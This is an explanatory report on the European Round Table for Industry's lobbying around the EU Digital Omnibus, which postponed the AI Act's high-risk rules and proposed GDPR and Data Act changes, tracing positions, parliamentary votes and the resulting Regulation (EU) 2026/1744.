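# The European Round Table for Industry and the Digital Omnibus that delayed parts of the EU AI Act

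## What is the European Round Table for Industry, and what did the Digital Omnibus propose?

The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) is a Brussels forum in which the chief executives and chairs of about 60 large European multinationals agree on what they want from governments and the EU. The Digital Omnibus is a package of two draft laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 19 November 2025. One, the AI omnibus, postponed the heaviest obligations in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and loosened some others. It became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The other, the data omnibus, would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, along with rules on data sharing, cookies and reporting security incidents. The ERT backed the package and asked the EU to go further.

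### The ERT

The Historical Archives of the European Union, in *European Round Table of Industrialists (ERT)*, trace the forum to 6 and 7 April 1983, when 17 businessmen met in Volvo's Paris boardroom at the initiative of the company's chief executive, Pehr G. Gyllenhammar. They thought that Europe had to modernise its industry to compete but had no common industrial policy for doing so, and they wanted an organisation that could tell political leaders this directly.

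ERT still draws its members from the very top of their companies. In a May 2025 leaflet, ERT (2025) put those companies' combined revenues at €2 trillion, their workforce at 5 million and their research spending at €60 billion a year. The chair was Jean-François van Boxmeer of Vodafone, and the members include the heads of the chemicals companies Borealis and Syensqo and, according to ERT's member list, the cement maker Heidelberg Materials. Companies like these build AI into products or use it in their plants and personnel departments, though selling AI is not their main business. Much of the AI Act applies to these uses.

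The forum's Committee on Tech, AI & Data handles digital policy. According to ERT's *Tech, AI & Data* page, the committee's co-chairs are Aiman Ezzat of Capgemini, a French IT services company, and Roy Jakobs of Royal Philips, a Dutch medical equipment maker. Philips has a direct interest in how the AI Act treats medical devices.

As of February 2025, the ERT's entry in the EU Transparency Register, a voluntary list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, gave an annual lobbying budget of €400,000 to €499,999. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued in *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) that this was unrealistically low for a group with more than 150 high-level Commission meetings in ten years. It may be right, but the number of meetings does not prove it, because a meeting with a commissioner costs the ERT little when the attendee is a chief executive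 paid by their own company. For the same reason, the budget is a poor measure of the ERT's access.

### The AI Act and its missing standards

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet detailed requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For instance, a company that offers an image generator has to mark the output as artificial. The Act does not regulate the remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

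A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and a program that ranks job applicants is a typical Annex III system. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Software that helps a hospital scanner detect tumours would be an Annex I system. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027.

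The requirements are general. A provider has to make its system robust, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what score is good enough. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, are supposed to provide that detail. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to work out for itself what is enough and be ready to defend the answer.

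The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too. By the autumn they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, some months after the rules for Annex III systems were due to start. Even that would have left companies short of time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites research in which businesses reported needing at least 12 months to comply with a single standard.

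The Commission turned out to be right on this point. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, was not published until October 2026, when the others were still in development.

### How the proposed delay worked

The missing standards were the European Commission's main reason for a delay. Its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), COM(2025) 836, adds that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would certify products. In the Commission's view, the extra costs to companies of keeping the August 2026 date would have outweighed the benefits.

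The Digital Omnibus proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of the support tools.

1. The Commission checks whether adequate support for compliance is available. This may include harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts) and guidelines.
2. If it finds that the support is adequate, it adopts a formal decision confirming this.
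3. The rules then apply to Annex III systems 6 months after the decision, and to Annex I systems 12 months after it.
4. If no decision has come, or if it comes too late for those periods to run their course, the rules apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The starting date is therefore always the earlier of two: the decision plus the waiting period, or the final date.

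| | Annex III system | Annex I system |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Program that ranks job applicants | Tumour-detection software in a scanner |
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Wait after a Commission decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Final date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Longest possible delay | 16 months | 12 months |

If the Commission had adopted its decision on 15 January 2027, soon after the standards bodies' target, the rules would have applied to the recruitment program from 15 July 2027, nearly a year later than planned, and to the scanner software from 15 January 2028, about five and a half months later than planned. If it had adopted the decision on 1 October 2027, the final dates would have applied instead. The recruitment program would have had to comply by 2 December 2027, only two months after the decision, rather than six months after it, on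 1 April 2028. The scanner software would have had to comply by 2 August 2028 rather than 1 October. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for Annex III systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed it for Annex I systems either.

Published accounts of the length of the delay differ. The Commission's announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), gave companies "up to 16 months to comply". That figure is the longest postponement for an Annex III system, not the time a company would have after the decision. Morrison Foerster counts up to 24 months for Annex I systems because it measures from August 2026. Measured from the original date for Annex I systems, the longest postponement was 12 months.

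The mechanism left much to the Commission's judgement. The proposal set no minimum number of standards that had to exist before the Commission could call the support adequate, and a company could not have known its actual deadline until the Commission made its decision.

A later start would also have exempted some products indefinitely. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission proposed to clarify that one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. For example, a recruitment program first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day under the original timetable. If the rules had instead started to apply in July 2027, it could have stayed on sale without meeting them as long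 as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities were an exception and had to comply by 2 August 2030.

The remaining changes to the AI Act were smaller. Companies would no longer have had to make sure their staff understood AI; instead, the Commission and the member states would have had to encourage them to do so. A provider that judged its own system not to be high-risk, for example because it did only preparatory work, would still have had to document that judgement but no longer to register the system in an EU database. The Commission also wanted to let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, and to lower the test for doing so from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Companies with generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would have had until 2 February 2027 to start marking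 their output. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, would have taken over the supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models.

The Digital Omnibus did not change the core requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission presented this as reassurance, while Morrison Foerster complained that companies got more time to comply but the rules were no simpler.

### The data omnibus

The second proposal, COM(2025) 837, is much broader. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) presents its changes to the GDPR as clarifications, but at least one of them concerns when the GDPR applies at all.

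That question depends on the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and passes the records to a software company. A recital of the GDPR treats coded data as personal if someone could use additional information to link them back to a person. Under the Commission's wording, whether the records are personal data would depend on who holds them. They would not be personal data for the software company if it had no means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the patients, but they would still be personal data for the hospital. They would not become personal data for the company merely because it might later pass them to someone who could identify the patients.

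The Council of European Dentists (CED), in *Digital Omnibus on GDPR* (2026), objects that protection would then vary from company to company, depending on what each claims about its own abilities. This is slightly overstated, because the test concerns the means a company is reasonably likely to use, and a company could not meet it just by claiming ignorance. But the company would apply the test first, and if it decided that the data were not personal, it would also treat the GDPR's special protection for health data as irrelevant.

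The main change for AI training is a new Article 88c. The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. The new article would expressly state that developing and operating an AI system can count as such an interest. The company would still have to weigh the two sides, keep the data to a minimum and give people an unconditional right to object. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) also notes that other laws could limit the use of this basis, and that the company would still have to ask for consent where EU or national law explicitly requires it.

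A companion rule deals with sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident. A developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data, then remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer could leave the data in place, provided it kept them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. CED doubts that a developer can guarantee this, because a model stores what it has learned in numerical weights, not in records that someone can look up and block. This is a serious technical objection, and the proposed wording does not specify how a developer would prove it had succeeded.

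The Commission also wants to reduce the number of cookie banners. Websites now need consent before they place most cookies on a visitor's device. The Commission would keep consent as the general rule where cookies collect personal data, but drop it for certain low-risk purposes. It would also ask standards bodies for a common format that lets browsers pass on their users' choices automatically. Like the AI Act, this part of the plan depends on standards that do not yet exist. Websites would have to respect the browser's signal six months after the standards became available, but media companies would be exempt because they depend on advertising.

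Companies would also only have to report higher-risk data breaches to the authorities, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build a single online entry point where a company could file one report to meet its obligations under several laws.

The last large group of changes concerns the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and requires makers of connected products to give users the data those products generate. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, its official summary of the data omnibus, lists the main changes. Manufacturers could refuse to hand over trade secrets where there was a substantial risk of a leak to countries outside the EU. Governments could demand data from businesses only in public emergencies. Custom-made cloud services and some smaller providers would be exempt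 from some of the rules that make it easier for customers to switch providers. The Commission would also merge three older data laws into the Data Act.

The Commission claimed that the Digital Omnibus would save "up to" €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, although the European Parliament's summary gives the figure as "at least" €5 billion. The summary breaks this down into €1 billion a year and a further €1 billion in one-off costs, which adds up to only €4 billion over three years. The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus alone would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did no formal impact assessment of that half of the package because it considered the amendments technical, with no real options to compare. A figure of €150 billion a year, published the same day, belongs to a separate proposal for digital "business wallets", which companies could use to sign and exchange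 official documents.

After the Commission proposes a regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have equal power to amend it. It becomes law only if Parliament approves it by a majority and the Council approves the same text by a qualified majority, according to heise's *EU Commission launches "Digital Package" with "Omnibus"*.

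## What did the ERT ask for before and after the proposal?

In 2024 and early 2025 the ERT asked the EU to apply the AI Act clearly and consistently, and its recommendations on the Act did not include a delay. By March 2026 the Commission had proposed a delay, and the ERT wanted a longer one, along with a review of the whole Act and a rewrite of much of the Data Act. Between those dates a group of chief executives publicly demanded a two-year pause. That demand came from another organisation, though a few of the chief executives belonged to the ERT.

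### From implementation to postponement

The ERT published *The Digital Transformation of Industry* in July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force. It welcomed the Act's risk-based approach but complained that EU rules on AI had become excessive, unclear and in places contradictory. It asked for standards and guidelines, with "enough time for companies to prepare", and urged the Commission to be "lenient and practical" in deciding which Annex III uses count as high-risk. It did not ask the EU to move the high-risk deadlines, which were then two and three years away. On data, it wanted the EU to make existing laws work before writing new ones, and it wanted data sharing for AI training to be voluntary or based on contracts.

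The ERT backed its case with a survey of 1,800 European executives, 62% of whom agreed that overly complex or stringent regulation would harm Europe's competitiveness. This is weak evidence, because few people would defend regulation already labelled as excessive in the question. The finding that only 46% thought the EU's AI rules were clear is stronger evidence. The survey came from the research institute of Capgemini, whose chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, chaired the ERT's digital committee.

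In February 2025, when the Commission published an earlier simplification package on sustainability reporting, ERT (2025) called for a "moratorium on administrative burden" without mentioning the AI Act. The following month, ERT's *Harnessing Generative AI for Europe's Industrial Future* (2025) described the Act as demanding, pointed to fines of up to 7% of turnover, and told companies they would have to assess the risks of their systems by 2026. It called for "consistent and harmonised implementation" and quick guidance on the high-risk rules. It also asked that secondary legislation and codes of practice add nothing to what the Act required.

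None of this would have moved a deadline. But the ERT wrote before the standards bodies had officially missed their first deadline, so its silence on a delay does not show that it opposed one.

The idea reached the Council that spring. On 10 April Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, invited industry groups to a roundtable on simplifying digital rules. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025) names the ERT among 13 organisations that attended. The note includes a stop-the-clock proposal, a short separate law that only postpones deadlines, for cases where standards are missing, and gives the AI Act as an example. The presidency wrote that it had favoured ideas that stakeholders raised repeatedly, but it did not record who had raised this one, so the ERT may have argued for it or only heard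 others do so.

### The chief executives' letter of July 2025

On 3 July 2025 the heads of several dozen companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the request. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the rules for general-purpose models due within a month. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules and pointed out that the code of practice for general-purpose models had not yet been published. They wanted the two years to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the law before it applied.

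Press counts of the signatories varied. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* reported more than 40 companies, while Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported nearly 50 chief executives. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 organisations. A later copy on the initiative's website has 58 names, some from trade associations.

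Five of the 58 led companies with a seat in the ERT:

- Guillaume Faury of Airbus
- Christophe Fouquet of ASML
- Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz
- Roy Jakobs of Philips
- Patrick Pouyanné of TotalEnergies

Membership of the ERT is personal, however, and ERT's May 2025 leaflet lists Nils Andersen, not Fouquet, as the member from ASML. So only four signatories were ERT members at the time, out of about 60. Kroet also named Siemens, whose chair was a member, but the company on the letter is Siemens Energy, a separate firm with no ERT member. Ezzat did not sign. ERT's *Members list* (2026) shows that by June 2026 Fouquet had joined the forum and Faury was part of its leadership.

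The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quotes him explaining that the deadlines were in the law. But RCR Wireless reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, had promised to decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if the standards and guidelines were not ready. The Commission proposed its delay four and a half months after Regnier's answer.

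Before making the proposal, the Commission published a call for evidence on 16 September covering data law, the reporting of cybersecurity incidents and the application of the AI Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Anyone could reply until 14 October (Euronews, 2025). No reply from the ERT was found, though the Commission's feedback portal may hold one. Nor was any ERT statement found from 19 November, the day of the proposal. The employers' confederation BusinessEurope welcomed the package that day as a response to long-standing business demands, in *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025).

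### The position paper of March 2026

The ERT's detailed requests came almost four months later, in an "expert paper" by a working group of its Committee on Tech, AI & Data. The group supported the package but called its scope too limited (ERT, 2026). The chief executives did not sign the paper, though the group wrote in the ERT's name throughout.

The ERT's biggest request on AI was to postpone the "remaining provisions" of the AI Act by 24 months. It wanted the EU to use that time to review the Act and prepare a revised framework, whereas the Commission wanted to give companies more time to comply with largely the same rules. The ERT did not say which provisions it meant or when the 24 months would begin. If the delay were counted from the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have started on 2 August 2028 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2029 for Annex I systems, which is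 8 and 12 months later than the Commission's final dates. The wording also seems to cover duties, such as marking AI-generated images, that do not depend on the missing high-risk standards.

The ERT also asked that harmonised standards be available at least 12 months before the high-risk rules apply. The Commission had offered six months for Annex III systems, counted from its own decision rather than from the release of the standards. If the last standard relevant to a recruitment program had come out on 1 March 2027, the provider would have had until 1 March 2028 to comply under the ERT's rule, but only until 2 December 2027 at the latest under the Commission's.

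Twelve months is a reasonable request, given how long businesses say it takes to comply with a single standard. But the ERT wanted the rules to wait for the standards and mentioned no final date. Taken literally, its request would have let the standards bodies, which had already missed two deadlines, delay the law for as long as the standards were late.

The ERT's other AI requests were more modest. It wanted European standards to match international ones, and guidance on terms such as "safety component". It also proposed a central EU list of general-purpose models that comply with the Act. A company building a product on someone else's model could then rely on the list, and authorities in different countries would not have to assess the same model again. The ERT also asked for a "streamlined interaction" between the AI Act and existing EU safety law for products such as machinery and medical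 devices.

The ERT went further on data, asking for data sharing between businesses to become voluntary by default. Under the Data Act, a factory that buys a packaging machine can demand the data the machine generates and have the manufacturer share them with an independent repair firm. The ERT would have left this to contracts and to industry codes of conduct recognised by the Commission. It argued that industrial customers negotiate on an equal footing, for instance through tenders. That is plausible when a carmaker orders 200 robots, but much less so when a small workshop buys one machine on the manufacturer's standard terms. The ERT made no exception for such buyers.

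If data sharing stayed compulsory, the ERT wanted it limited to raw data, meaning the unprocessed readings of a single sensor, with whatever changes were needed to make them usable. In the factory's case, the manufacturer would have to share the vibration readings from a bearing but could keep a forecast that the bearing will soon fail.

The ERT also wanted companies to be able to refuse access on grounds of trade secrets or cybersecurity without notifying an authority. It considered the existing safeguard too weak because a company might still have to disclose a secret once the parties had agreed on security measures, and no court could restore secrecy after a leak. The concern about trade secrets is fair, but the ERT's remedy would let the manufacturer refuse first and leave the customer to challenge the refusal before a dispute-settlement body or a court.

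The ERT also asked for the Data Act's transition period to be extended from 12 to 36 months, with some duties phased in afterwards. The Act had already been applicable for six months when the ERT made this request, and the ERT did not say when the 36 months would start.

The ERT's request on the Data Act's rules for switching cloud provider fits poorly with its earlier papers. In July 2024 it wanted the EU to enforce the Act effectively so that a European cloud industry could grow, and in March 2025 it described switching as a stumbling block that the Act was meant to remove. Now it wanted to exempt software that customers rent online, and platforms on which they build their own applications, from the switching rules. The rules would still have covered basic computing and storage, where European companies mainly depend on large American providers. The exemption would have helped European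 sellers of business software. SAP is the largest of these, and its chief executive was on the ERT's 2025 membership lists. ERT members that only buy such software would have lost some protection.

On the GDPR, the ERT mainly wanted less paperwork. Companies must keep a record of how they process personal data, and the ERT wanted to make this optional where the risk is low. It also wanted shorter contracts between companies and the suppliers that process data for them. A company that sends personal data outside the EU may have to assess whether the destination protects the data well enough. The ERT preferred pre-approved measures for each country, with the service provider in that country responsible for compliance.

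More contentiously, the ERT wanted to narrow people's right to obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds on them. Organisations can already resist "excessive" requests, and the ERT wanted that term to include harassment and "fishing expeditions" for legal leverage, particularly in personnel matters and before lawsuits. Some requests are surely tactical, but an employee who suspects an unfair dismissal may have few other ways to find out what managers wrote. The employer would also be the first to judge whether the request was a fishing expedition.

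The ERT asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's approach to pseudonymised data, under which coded records can be personal data for one holder but not for another. It made no request about Article 88c, the proposed provision on legitimate interest and AI.

The ERT's cybersecurity requests followed the same pattern as its requests on AI. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, also depends on unfinished standards, more than 40 of them by the ERT's count. The ERT wanted those standards at least 18 months before the law applies, and exemptions for products that other EU laws already cover. It supported a single entry point for reporting incidents, but wanted one in each member state that would automatically pass the information to every authority concerned. It also pointed out that reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act was to begin on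 11 September 2026, while the Commission's entry point might not be ready until 18 months after the data omnibus entered into force.

### The joint industry statement

On 12 March 2026 the ERT joined other lobby groups in a shorter and in one respect more radical appeal to the Parliament and the Council. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, coordinated the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which has 48 signatories. The announcement, *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026), gives a lower number, possibly because three groups signed late.

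The signatories wanted products already covered by EU safety law to move from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Section A includes machinery, medical devices and radio equipment. When AI in one of these products is high-risk, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, in addition to the product law. Section B mostly covers transport, such as cars, aircraft and trains. For these products the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, but the Commission has to take them into account when it makes new rules under the relevant product law. Until it does, manufacturers have only the existing product law to follow.

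The argument for the move is that without it, companies face two or three layers of regulation. The maker of an AI-enabled scanner would have to show that it complies with both medical device law and the AI Act, and the signatories feared that overlapping or conflicting paperwork would delay certification. Moving the scanner to Section B would solve that problem, but it would remove the AI requirements until someone wrote replacements.

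Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, illustrate the risk with a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They wrote after the May 2026 deal took machinery out of the directly applicable rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into machinery law. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

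In its own paper, the ERT had asked only for a smoother fit between the AI Act and the laws in Section A. By signing the joint statement, it supported removing the products those laws cover from the section.

The signatories also asked Parliament and the Council to request a stop-the-clock proposal, a separate law containing only the delay. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in less than five months, and the AI omnibus would postpone them only if the two institutions agreed on the whole text in time. The signatories cited the sustainability package of February 2025. Parliament had used an urgent procedure that skipped the committee stage, and approved that postponement on 3 April, about five weeks after the Commission proposed it. A separate delay would also have suited groups that wanted bigger changes to the Act, because they could have kept negotiating without a deadline.

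To show what compliance costs, the signatories used figures for small and medium-sized companies:

| Figure in the statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Up to €319,000 at the start for a high-risk system, then up to €150,000 a year | The Commission's own analysis; the initial figure is from its original impact assessment |
| €600,000 at the start, cutting profits by 30–40% | A March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute |
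| About €500 billion a year for complying with regulation across the EU economy | DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate, which scales up a 2014 figure |

The €600,000 figure comes from people who were campaigning for a delay. Robert Kilian, the study's first author, signed the July 2025 letter for the German AI Association, and General Catalyst led the initiative behind that letter. The figure isn't necessarily wrong, but it is hardly independent. It includes more than €200,000 for external certification and about €100,000 a year for staff, a recurring expense that seems out of place in an initial cost. If the full €600,000 fell in one year, a 30–40% loss of profit would imply a company with an annual profit of €1.5 million to €2 million. That could be a serious burden for such a company, but we can infer very little from it about the companies in the ERT, whose revenues average tens of billions of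 euros. The €500 billion figure is not specific to the AI Act.

No ERT comment on the May 2026 deal or on the final regulation has come to light.

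## How did civil society and the European Parliament respond, and what became law?

Civil society groups criticised both halves of the Digital Omnibus but did not stop the delay to the AI Act. Parliament accepted the delay by a large majority and replaced the Commission's conditional dates with fixed ones. Most members who withheld support in the final vote belonged to groups that wanted to loosen the Act further. The other half of the package, the data omnibus, is not yet law. In October 2026 the Council agreed a position that leaves out the proposed new definition of personal data, and Parliament is due to agree its own position in February 2027.

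### The objections

In November 2025, 127 organisations signed a letter against the package. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) recalls that trade unions, consumer organisations and many other groups saw the package as the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights. This criticism covers several complaints, some stronger than others.

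The objection to the delay is that people affected by high-risk systems go without some legal protections for longer. Suppose a recruitment program rejects a job applicant in January 2027. Under the original timetable, the program's provider would already have had to check the training data for bias, design the program so that a person could oversee it, and keep records that would let an authority find out what went wrong. Because of the delay, none of these duties applies yet, though the applicant can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law.

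A more serious problem is that the final law keeps the exemption for systems already on the market, so people ranked by a recruitment program first sold in November 2027 may never get the protection.

The Commission's main reply was that the missing standards made the August 2026 date too costly, and this is a good argument. When Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, the Commission also promised in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that implementation would be easier with no loss to safety or fundamental rights. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, when the requirements meant to protect people do not apply.

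The objections to the data omnibus concern permanent changes. noyb, a privacy group chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues in its *Ranking* that the Commission's definition of personal data would have narrowed the GDPR so far that even online advertising fell outside it. Advertising companies often know people by a number stored in a cookie, not by name. If the data were personal only for a company that could identify the person behind the number, these companies could argue that the GDPR did not apply to them. That argument is less certain to succeed than noyb suggests, because the test would still include any means a company was reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

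The Commission called the new wording a clarification, but the EU's own data protection authorities disagreed. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. His warning carries more weight than a campaign group's opinion because his office supervises how the EU institutions apply data protection law.

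noyb's other main complaint is that AI companies would get a "free pass" to use personal data without consent. This is an exaggeration, because the Commission's proposal came with safeguards. But one of them, the right to object, is weak: people can only use it if they know that a company is training a model on their data, and many will not.

Trade unions worry about employees in particular. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights at work.

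The institute's study also discusses the complaint that the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. The Commission had already said that its amendments in the AI omnibus were technical and left no real options to compare. That was wrong on the most important point, because fixed dates were an obvious alternative to dates that depended on a Commission decision, and Parliament chose them four months later. Some governments made the same complaint about the data half of the package. According to Rudl, Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects of its cookie rules before proposing them.

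### From a near-consensus to 174 abstentions

On 18 March 2026, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved a joint position on the AI omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

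Parliament wanted fixed dates to give companies predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also wanted to ban "nudifier" systems, which make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. It wanted less strict obligations under the AI Act for products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, radio equipment and toys.

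Parliament and the Council, then chaired by Cyprus, reached a deal early on 7 May. They kept Parliament's dates for high-risk systems and the ban on nudifiers. They also exempted machinery from the Act's directly applicable requirements, but not medical devices, radio equipment or toys. The two committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports.

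On 16 June the full Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, while the number of votes against had risen by only 12. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which compiles Parliament's official roll calls, gives the result by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
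|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
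| Members without a group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the European People's Party cast 135 of the 174 abstentions. In the debate the day before, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said the group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots and the Sovereign Nations group also thought the law did not go far enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected but lost by 468 votes to 135.

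The ECR had tabled its own amendments. As Pisonero Hernàndez explains in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, one would have made clear that the Act does not cover research, testing and development before an AI system goes on sale, and another would have limited the high-risk category to systems with a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on them because a majority backed the deal as it stood. The narrower concession on products may help explain why support fell after March, although the complaints in the debate were more general.

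In the debate, The Left and the Greens both argued that there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the nudifier ban. Three quarters of the Greens who voted then supported the deal, while three quarters of The Left opposed it, making The Left the only group in which most members voted against. Renew thought the simplification was too timid, but most of its members voted in favour.

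National politics also affected the vote. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained and only 7 voted for the deal. French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, though most of their colleagues from other countries supported it (Szczepanski, *AI Omnibus*, 2026).

The two members who had steered the law through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, stressed that the deal preserved the Act's architecture and extended only certain deadlines, the European Parliament reported. McNamara's description is more accurate, because most of the Act's remaining provisions still began to apply on 2 August 2026 and the pause covered mainly the high-risk rules.

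The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have started. A Parliament research page gives the adoption date as 29 May, which conflicts with the record of both votes and may be a mistake for 29 June.

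### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 does

Parliament and the Council accepted most of the delay but took back some of the other concessions that the Commission had offered companies. The main differences between the proposal and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are these:

| | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 6 months after a Commission decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
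| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 12 months after a Commission decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated output, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a particular level |
| Systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
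| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Where "necessary" | Where "strictly necessary" |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | AI requirements move into machinery law |
| Nudifier systems | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The law no longer ties the dates to the readiness of standards and instead fixes them at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies can now plan around a known deadline, but the rules can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner. Under the proposal, a Commission decision in January 2027 that the standards were ready would have required a recruitment program to comply that July. Under the law, it has until 2 December 2027. If the standards are late, the deadline is the same as under the proposal.

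Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the Commission is to make sure support measures are ready "in due time", but the recital sets no consequence if they are not. A company can therefore still reach December 2027 without the standards it needs, as critics of the original timetable feared would happen in August 2026.

Machinery moves to Section B of Annex I. The new AI requirements in machinery law must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other Annex I systems, so there should be no gap if the Commission is on time.

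Other products stay in Section A, but their makers may get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act requirements because a product law already provides the same or better protection. For example, if medical device law required equally strict risk management, the Commission could limit the matching duty in the AI Act, but it cannot reduce the overall level of protection. How much this helps the maker of a hospital scanner will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

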